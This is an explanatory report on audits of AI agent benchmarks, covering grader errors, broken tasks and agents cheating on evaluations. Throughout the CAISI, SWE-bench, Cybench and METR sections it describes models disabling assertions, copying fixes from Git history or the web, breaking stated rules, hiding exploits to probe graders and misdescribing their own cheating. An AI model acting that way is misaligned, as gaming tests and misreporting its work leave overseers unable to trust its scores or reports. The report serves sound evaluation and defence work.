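Agents that operate a computer through its screen can often complete a task in several ways, which makes automatic grading harder. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 public runs, all recorded as failures, from five benchmarks. They gave each run one of four labels: a real failure, correct work that the grader rejected, a broken task, or unclear.

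GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. They disagreed on the verdict for about 11 runs, and more often on why the agent had failed. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs with any disagreement, plus 30 on which the models agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. These are the final labels:

| Benchmark | Runs | Real failure | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
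|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office forms) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The grader had rejected correct work in 10.7% of the runs, and another 4.7% failed because the task was broken. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader's text matching rejected the list. On OSWorld, the grader missed valid solutions that led to a different end state. Some AssistantBench tasks were broken because they sent agents to the live web, where they ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. A broken OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery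 data.

The 10.7% is the share of recorded failures that were actually correct. Calculating the share of correct runs that the grader rejects also requires the pass rate. If an agent's recorded pass rate is 20% and all its passes are genuine, wrongly rejected runs make up about 8.5% of all runs and 30% of the correct ones. If the pass rate is 80%, the grader rejects 2.6% of correct runs.

It is also hard to say how common such errors are in general. Dong and colleagues sampled similar numbers of runs from most of the benchmarks, so their overall rate is an average over this mix. They found no errors in WorkArena's 24 runs, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. For the whole sample, the 95% confidence interval for wrong fail verdicts (rejected correct work plus broken tasks) is 10.4% to 22.0%. That interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, and the readers also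 disagreed with each other. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong.

The number of grading errors found also depends on what the log contains. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of correct work marked wrong instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who saves only the text of such runs will therefore miss many of the grader's mistakes.

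### Auditing passes as well as failures

Like the rubric for τ-bench, the study by Dong and colleagues covers only failures, so it can't detect undeserved passes. Reviewing only failures also biases the corrected score, because the reviewer can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. Let *P* be the recorded pass rate, *a* the share of passes that are undeserved and *b* the share of failures that were really correct:

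corrected pass rate = *P*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *P*)*b*

A review of failures alone treats *a* as zero. Suppose an agent passed 600 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers read 100 random passes and 100 random failures, and find 8 undeserved passes and 11 wrongly rejected runs. The corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.11, or 59.6%, almost the same as the recorded 60%. Had they read only the failures, they would have "corrected" it to 64.4%, which is further from the truth than the score they started with. (The standard error of the 59.6% is about two points.)

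Checking passing runs matters more as scores rise. At a recorded pass rate of 95%, correcting wrongly failed runs can add at most 5 points, but if one in ten passes is undeserved, the score is 9.5 points too high.

A two-way audit could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as success, including any method the agent must use or avoid.
2. Draw random samples of passes and failures separately, and hide the grades from the readers.
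3. Ask of every run whether the agent completed the task by permitted means. If it didn't, check whether the task was possible, for example by running a reference solution.
4. Compare the readers' answers with the grades, and calculate the corrected pass rate with the formula above.
5. Repair the grader or task, then regrade or rerun every agent.

Testing the grader directly also helps, using varied correct solutions and incomplete ones that it should reject. If CORE-Bench's developers had submitted an answer that differed from their own by a rounding error, they would have found the zero-width ranges before any agent encountered them.

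Whether work should pass depends on what the test is meant to measure. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents often wrote code that worked but was unpolished. That code should pass a test of working code, but not a test of finished contributions.

Nadgir and colleagues audited CORE-Bench in 2026, after Opus 4.5 had nearly reached the maximum score. They used language models to look for valid answers among the failed runs, and for passing runs that hadn't reproduced the paper properly. They also checked whether agents could read an answer from files that existed before the run. The audit found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. The review of late 2025 had reported no shortcuts, so its 95% figure may be too high. The audit doesn't show by how much, because a task that allows a shortcut can also be solved without using it. On the corrected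 tasks, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%, but with only 39 tasks the confidence interval runs from 76% to 96%.

Even this audit checked failures more closely than passes. People read the logs of every failed task, but read passes only if a model had flagged them. Nadgir and colleagues also built a second set of tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering, and cut it to 24 tasks after a first audit. When they read the failures from 12 more agents, they removed another five tasks and regraded one, so a quarter of the 24 had passed the first audit with a fault. Because the last round covered only failures, it could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not ones that were too easy to pass.

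## Searching logs for cheating: CAISI and the public leaderboards

Most of the audits described so far began with failed runs. In 2025, CAISI instead searched the logs of its own past evaluations for passes that the agent hadn't earned. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as a model solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluators meant to measure and what they built, so that the score loses its meaning.

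CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on the web. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task, for example by disabling a check that its code would fail.

Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for validity, so CAISI didn't try to judge whether a model understood that its solution was out of bounds. The UK's AISI used a different definition in its July 2026 study of cheating, counting attempts to take a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, even if the attempt fails.

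### Three model reviewers and a human check

CAISI had three language models review each transcript. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, gave examples of what did and didn't count, and included an "other" category.

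The intended solutions came from the benchmarks' own files, such as the official patch for a SWE-bench task or a write-up of a Cybench challenge. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that these solutions made reviewers significantly more reliable. Capture-the-flag designers hide flags in many ways, so reviewers who didn't know the intended route sometimes mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut. Reviewers also struggled to tell from the transcript whether a run had passed, so CAISI gave them the score.

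Each reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 for every kind of cheating it found, explained its reasons, and listed the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the reviewers' scores and reported only cases with an average of at least 5. People checked every reported case of successful cheating.

Averaging makes the search cautious. If a reviewer that sees nothing counts as zero, a confidence of 10 from one reviewer out of three gives an average of 3.3, and the case is excluded. Averaging therefore removes any case that only one reviewer noticed, whether it is a false alarm or real.

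### What CAISI found

These are the cases in which cheating led to a pass, as CAISI reports them:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind | Runs | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 4 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or added code that only served the tests | Grader gaming | 5 | 0.2% |
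| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | not given | 4.8% |

The percentages pool all the models, which hides differences between them. Three of the four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and one from o3, while nine other models had none. CAISI ran the models different numbers of times, so GPT-5's rate is unclear. It would be 7.5% if GPT-5 ran each of the 40 tasks once, and 0.75% if it ran each ten times. On SWE-bench Verified, each model attempted 498 tasks once. o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming, about 1% of its runs, and o3 accounted for both lookups.

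In one of the o4-mini cases, duplicate entries caused an assertion (a built-in check that stops the program when something is wrong) to fail. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model turned off the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

CVE-Bench has a much higher rate because some of its tasks had loopholes that any model could use. Each task is meant to have the agent exploit a known software vulnerability and prove it by causing a particular effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. The grader checks only for the effect. On a few of the 15 tasks, several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability, for example by overwhelming the server with traffic. These models broke no stated rule, because CAISI's instructions hadn't said that the agent must use the vulnerability.

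CAISI describes the percentages as lower bounds. People checked only the cases that the reviewer models flagged, so the counts leave out any the models missed, and CAISI doesn't estimate how many they missed. The logs also came from older evaluations with different sets of models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often any one model cheats.

The table leaves out failed attempts, which were far more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag from the wording of a challenge, some in most of their attempts, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the test files, which had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. Failed attempts don't inflate scores, but they show which loopholes models will look for. The same edits could succeed on a new test that doesn't restore the files.

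### Answers on the web and conflicting instructions

CAISI published excerpts from its transcripts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project that found leaked examples in a TAU-bench scaffold, published all its logs, which cover 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Its team used Docent to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and the scientific programming test SciCode.

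On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers, either in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, or in a paper. Some agents also raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests.

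The team hand-checked only flagged logs, so the count of eight cases is again a minimum. Eight is a small share of the 1,634 transcripts, but that total includes transcripts from two benchmarks on which the agents had other tasks.

The search also found a fault that lowered scores. AssistantBench's instructions required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models tried to follow both by writing an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong. The benchmark also prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence.

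### The SWE-bench history leak

An agent can find the answer without using the web if it is already in the agent's working directory. SWE-bench gives the agent a copy of a software project from before its developers fixed a particular bug. The copy includes the project's Git history, a record of every change to the code. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that the history also contained later changes, including the fix. Agents could search the history for words from the bug report and read the solution.

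The SWE-bench team hosts logs of the submissions to its leaderboard. According to CAISI, these logs allowed outsiders to assess how the loophole had affected earlier results. CAISI also searched its own logs for use of the loophole and found that in some runs Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes, but never at the official fix for its task.

The SWE-bench maintainers removed the later history, but related benchmarks still had the same mistake. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how the AI developer Poolside encountered it. Over one weekend, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro and reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The team read some runs and found the agent searching the history. The team also found the leak in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a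 lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, and sent fixes to the maintainers of the affected software.

After Poolside removed the history, agents looked for the fix on GitHub, which hosts most of the projects. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried package registries (sites from which programmers install software) and web archives, though they didn't always succeed.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much such lookups add to a score. Jain's company, Cursor, makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing whether they had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it had searched the Git history for the fix. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

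Cursor then removed the history, blocked the web except for package registries, and ran the models again:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Lookups can therefore change a ranking as well as a score. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and setting on the related SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 ranks ninth with open access and last in the sealed environment.

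The sealed scores may still be too high. Cursor left package registries open so that agents could install software, but CAISI had seen o3 use a package manager to download a library's latest version and read the fix there. Some agents may also remember the fix from training. But the sealed environment also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with copied fixes. Cursor has a commercial interest in doubts about public benchmarks because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its results reflect worst on its own model.

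### Scaffolds that contained the answers

In other cases, the scaffold supplied the solution and the model didn't have to look for it. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an audit of public logs by Stein, Brown and colleagues (April 2026), found such a scaffold. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* confirms several cases on its own leaderboard:

- The agent ForgeCode starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it into that file.
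- The developer of the agent Pilot had uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of the agent's setup. The developer called this an accident left over from its internal testing.
- OB-1, another agent, had encrypted solutions stored inside its program. Its developer has apologised publicly.

Terminal-Bench uses "reward hacking" when a model exploits a loophole, and "cheating" when a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. CAISI's "cheating" includes what Terminal-Bench calls reward hacking, so the two organisations' counts of "cheating" measure different things.

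A scanner that looks only for suspicious searches by the model could miss all three cases. If the solution is already in the agent's instructions, the rest of the transcript may look like competent work. An auditor needs the full input to the model, including files the scaffold created. If the solutions are encrypted, the auditor may also need the agent's program.

### Why estimates for Cybench range from 0.3% to 37%

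Stein and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, more than ten times CAISI's figure of 0.3%. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, who cite both numbers, report 37.1% from their own experiment. They work at the security company Dreadnode and ran 22 models on 23 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted and what it divided by:

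| Search | Counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 passes with cheating | all logs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 16 passes with cheating | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 78 passes with cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 78 passes with cheating | 506 runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 167 runs with an attempt | 506 runs | 33.0% |

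CAISI's share of all logs shows how much cheating raised the pass rate. If 0.3% of all runs passed through cheating, the pass rate was at most 0.3 percentage points too high. The other denominator shows how far a reader can trust a pass. The two are related by the pass rate:

share of passes = share of all runs / pass rate

CAISI doesn't report the pass rate for these logs. If a third of the runs passed, cheating accounts for about 0.9% of the passes. The different denominators would explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 3.4% only if about 9% of the runs passed, which seems low for a group that includes GPT-5 and o3. Stein and colleagues therefore probably found more cheating per pass, but they studied different runs and also counted agents that overwrote tests.

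The 37.1% figure comes from different conditions. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent a web search tool and, in the baseline condition, no rule against using it to find the answer. They suggest that earlier studies found less cheating partly because their instructions already discouraged it. This can't explain CAISI's figure, since CAISI hadn't told its agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs on Cybench either. A ready-made search tool and newer models are more likely reasons for the difference.

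Their definition is also wider. A search counts as cheating if the query shows that the agent was looking for a solution, for example by naming the competition, whether or not it found anything. If the agent finds nothing useful and then solves the task on its own, the result is still a "cheated pass".

To find cheating, a model judged every transcript, and a text search looked for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered the transcripts where the two disagreed, and a person decided any cases that were still unresolved. The text search was necessary because the judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as the tested model's single search for flag files at step 200. CAISI's reviewers may have missed similar cases in long runs.

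The same model can have very different cheating rates in different tests. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks in the baseline condition and on 8.7% under the strictest instructions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that it attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, which have explicit rules. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rules, the tools and the denominator.

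### Is a success by any route still a success?

One might object that none of this makes the agents less capable. Programmers often look up fixes, and this isn't considered cheating. An attacker who takes a server offline has succeeded, whichever weakness he used. Finding a fix in the repository's history, or recognising that a task comes from a public benchmark, also takes skill that models lacked a few years ago. On this view, if a customer wants a bug fixed and the agent fixes it, the method shouldn't matter.

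CAISI answers that these successes are real but show a different ability from the one the test is meant to measure. SWE-bench is supposed to predict how well an agent fixes bugs that nobody has fixed yet, when there is no later version to copy from. An agent that passes by finding the official fix has shown that it can search, but a software company can't use its score to predict how it will do on the company's own new bugs. The sealed reruns suggest that this difference matters in practice, since Composer 2.5 lost more than a quarter of its score.

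CAISI also points out that if one model looks up the answer and another keeps to the apparent spirit of the task, the test unfairly penalises the second model. A ranking of the two then partly measures their willingness to use loopholes.

The objection is stronger when the same route would be available in real use. On a Terminal-Bench task about reconstructing an image-rendering program, Poolside's agent found a similar small program on its creator's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues were unwilling to call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important part of software engineering. The CVE-Bench crashes are also mixed evidence. They show that the model can take such a server offline, which a security analyst may want to know, but they don't show that it can exploit the intended vulnerability.

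Evaluators can therefore ask whether the agent could have used the same method on the real problem that the task represents. On a real problem, it could read documentation or borrow a known technique, but it couldn't read next year's version of the code. Some cases will still be borderline. If evaluators want to measure search as well, they can say so and leave the web open, as Jain recommends for tests of how agents use the context of a real project.

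### Clearer rules

CAISI found from its logs that some of its instructions were at fault. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up additional details of the vulnerability and limited them to the files they were given. But CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the target software's source code, as human researchers would. The new rules allow this, forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it, and state that causing the exploit's effect by another method counts as a failure. CAISI's reviewers also raised fewer false alarms with the clearer prompts.

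The experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues shows how much rules can achieve. They ran each model with no rule, with a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and with a severe warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure:

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes with cheating | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 | 132 |
| Short | 18.6% | 30 | 174 |
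| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 174 |

(The middle row covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 made no valid attempts under the short instruction.)

The severe warning reduced web searches for solutions from 161 runs to 25, but it did not reduce attempts to find the flag in the agent's own environment, which went from 15 runs to 20. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small changes for a single model may be chance, but the overall decline is large.

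Poolside similarly found that cheating fell but didn't stop when it added a sentence to its SWE-bench Pro prompts telling agents not to copy solutions. Adams and colleagues think the sentence is still useful, because evaluators can fairly penalise an agent for breaking an explicit rule.

### Closed loopholes

Blocking internet access is more reliable than asking a model not to use it. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. For cybersecurity evaluations, it allows software installation and an approved list of websites, because its logs showed agents using the web legitimately, such as to read documentation. Other fixes include deleting leaked solutions from the environment, restoring test files before grading, and adding tests that the agent can't see.

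These restrictions can break the test. When Poolside tried to block GitHub, parts of its own testing software still needed the site to install programs. Some Terminal-Bench tasks can't be done offline, including one that requires the agent to download a video. Cutting off the web for those tasks would prevent undeserved passes, but it would also make agents fail for reasons unrelated to their ability.

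Evaluators can also look for leaks before running an agent. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) ran two web searches for each of 20 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, one for the task's identifier and one for a distinctive phrase from its description. It checked whether the first ten results led to the solution. It treated search hits and automatic flags in logs only as leads, and confirmed a leak only after a person had read the original source.

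### Zeroed, discarded and rerun results

For scores evaluators already have, CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs if they are rare, or adding a check to the grader that marks them as failures if they are common. Terminal-Bench gives a run zero if the model found the solution on the internet, and removes a submission if the developer tampered with the test.

A zero is a sensible rule for a competition, because it removes the incentive to cheat. As an estimate of ability it can be far too low. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks and had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes. If the audited runs are the ones behind that score, counting every such pass as a failure leaves:

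0.871 × (1 − 0.63) = 32%

In the sealed environment, the same model scored 73%. It could apparently fix most of the bugs whose solutions it had looked up, and perhaps looked them up because that was quicker. The remaining leaks could mean the true figure is somewhat lower, but they would have to be very large to bring it down to 32%.

The Cybench experiment gave a similar result. Leaving out Grok 4.20, the models passed 205 tasks without a rule and 204 with the short instruction, while the number of passes with cheating fell from 75 to 30. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, only 8 of them cleanly, but with the short instruction it passed 20, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its baseline score as inflated 2.4 times, which is the ratio of all passes to clean passes, but the model's ability to solve the tasks was much closer to its raw score. They recommend reporting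 the share of clean passes, which they call the solve rate, beside the pass rate. This helps readers see the problem, but the solve rate is best read as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

A rerun without the loophole gives the best estimate, but it costs more and isn't always possible for models that their developers have withdrawn. Evaluators who can't rerun can publish the score under several treatments of the affected runs. This is especially useful when the results feed into a fitted measure such as METR's time horizon, because relabelling runs can shift it considerably.

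Terminal-Bench used a rerun to address a different violation in September 2025, when it asked the developer of OB-1 to resubmit because the agent had run with altered time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 came first again under the correct limits. The encrypted solutions in OB-1's program show why the organiser also has to check a submitter's reruns.

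### Published logs

Terminal-Bench now requires submitters to provide a transcript for every passing run. An agent then reviews these runs for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings. Terminal-Bench also promised to release the reviewing agent so developers could check their runs before submitting them. The policy doesn't cover failed runs.

Public logs also reveal differences in set-up that scores don't show. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while it had been running the benchmark with internet access. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify which to use. Publishing a transcript of a successful run, however, also publishes a solution that later models could find or learn in training. CAISI suggests publishing only a representative subset of the tasks, or at least describing the configuration and how the evaluators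 reviewed the transcripts.

### What developers report in 2026

Many readers get benchmark scores from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the system cards or technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI reported cybersecurity evaluations, but none reported checking the results for cheating. The other three, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, published no cybersecurity benchmarks.

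In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a Cybench pass rate near 100% and called the benchmark saturated, but didn't mention a transcript audit. For Opus 4.7, the company searched transcripts of its software engineering evaluations and excluded cheated runs from the scores, but it reported no such search for cybersecurity. This matters because Opus 4.7 cheated in 8 of its 19 baseline passes in the Cybench experiment. Anthropic may have run checks it didn't report. The review dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover the cards of newer models.

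Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four of the company's agent benchmarks were open to cheating to some degree, through leaked history or web searches. Poolside removed the history from the affected tasks and reported scores only from the repaired versions. It then used a model judge to check every evaluation run of its two models, reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant cheating. The judge looked for specific methods Poolside already knew, and the report gives no error rate for it.

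AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It can't rely on the models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

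## One set of runs, three results: METR's time horizons

When Terminal-Bench gives zero to a run that copied its answer, the pass rate falls only by that run's share. METR calculates its time horizon by fitting a curve to the results, so a few runs on long tasks can change it far more. In June 2026, METR calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs under three rules for handling cheating, and got about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

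### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

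METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's results page, describes the procedure. METR hires experienced professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks. The agent then makes six independent runs on each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as:

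*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long. The fitting software searches for the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

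An invented example shows how much a few labels can matter. An agent makes 40 runs on one-hour tasks and passes 36, and 40 runs on four-hour tasks and passes 30. It also makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. In 5 of these it passes honestly, in 6 it fails, and in 9 it passes by cheating. (METR's own calculation also weights the tasks, which this one leaves out.)

| Treatment of the 9 cheating runs | Passes on 16-hour tasks | Overall pass rate | 50% horizon |
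|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5 of 20 | 71% | 8 hours |
| Discard | 5 of 11 | 78% | about 14 hours |
| Count as successes | 14 of 20 | 80% | about 64 hours |

The pass rate rises by nine percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the horizon grows eightfold. If the cheating runs count as successes, the agent does almost as well on 16-hour tasks (70%) as on four-hour tasks (75%). The fitted curve then falls so slowly that it reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. The agent never attempted a 64-hour task, so the 64-hour figure depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the tasks tested.

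METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but follows the assumption fairly closely elsewhere. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. This finding somewhat supports METR's curve for longer tasks, but it can't confirm the curve at lengths for which there are hardly any tasks.

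### From unfair failures to undeserved passes

METR's early guidance dealt mostly with runs that failed for the wrong reason. Besides the "spurious" failures discussed earlier, METR's 2024 guidelines describe two other kinds of failure. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A "tradeoff" failure has an easy fix that could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, if an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step very carefully, it could be told to hurry, but it might then make mistakes on other tasks.

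METR decides whether a failure in the model's behaviour is spurious by asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, the model might always assume its tasks are easy, rather than sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating their difficulty.

Evaluators may try to remove real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but they must count any that appear in the final test. They can either count or remove tradeoffs, as long as they try to fix the main ones during development.

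Under the guidelines, evaluators should read every test run that scored below the maximum and explain why it did. The guidelines also list warning signs in the scores. Success should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. If the agent often fails easy tasks, the set-up may be poor, and if it sometimes passes very hard ones, a lucky guess may be enough to pass them. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task could mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the environment sometimes crashes.

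This approach mainly protects against underestimating a dangerous model. But METR's guide to autonomy evaluations warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat its failures as spurious.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR reported a horizon of 137 minutes. A comment in a forum thread started by tdko puts the figure at 161 minutes without spurious failures, about 18% higher. If reviewers look only at failures, such a correction can only raise the estimate. But METR was also looking for undeserved passes. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR (2025) said that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had detected many cases of cheating.

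METR now flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks and infrastructure break. The human review removes false alarms, but cheating that goes unflagged still counts as success.

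Correct transcripts don't guarantee a correct horizon, because the scoring or the statistics can be wrong. METR reportedly disclosed in late 2025 that a scoring bug had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by 16%. The comment in tdko's thread puts that horizon at 113 minutes. If this figure predates the correction, the corrected horizon is about 135 minutes, and if it already includes the correction, the original was about 95 minutes. METR's public list of updates has no entry for this correction.

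The list does include a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026. According to 4o4 AI's summary of METR's analysis, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Nobody could have found the mistake by reading transcripts, because it arose after the runs had ended.

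### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR removed 15 of the suite's 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors (METR, 2026). Together these are almost a third of the original suite. METR also added 73 tasks, for a total of 228.

The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Critics had complained about a similar shortage in the first suite. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, that suite had just 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, and the leading models' horizons were in that range during 2025.

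Six runs per task don't make up for this. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run. If an agent has passed such a task five times, a sixth pass adds little information. The top of the scale therefore depends on about five tasks, although an agent makes 30 runs on them. A fault or loophole in one of those tasks can change all six results for that task.

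Even when an agent doesn't cheat, a shortage of hard tasks can make its time horizon estimate imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ends. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

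METR (2026) says its error bars have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and further for models that nearly solve the whole suite. The 18% change for GPT-5 and the 16% reported for Sonnet 4.5 are small compared with those error bars. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating was already changing estimates by a larger factor. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted. The article is AI-generated, so these figures are less certain than METR's own. If they are right, the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of 2.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor was at least 24.

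### GPT-5.6 Sol under three rules

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These are METR's estimates:

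| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

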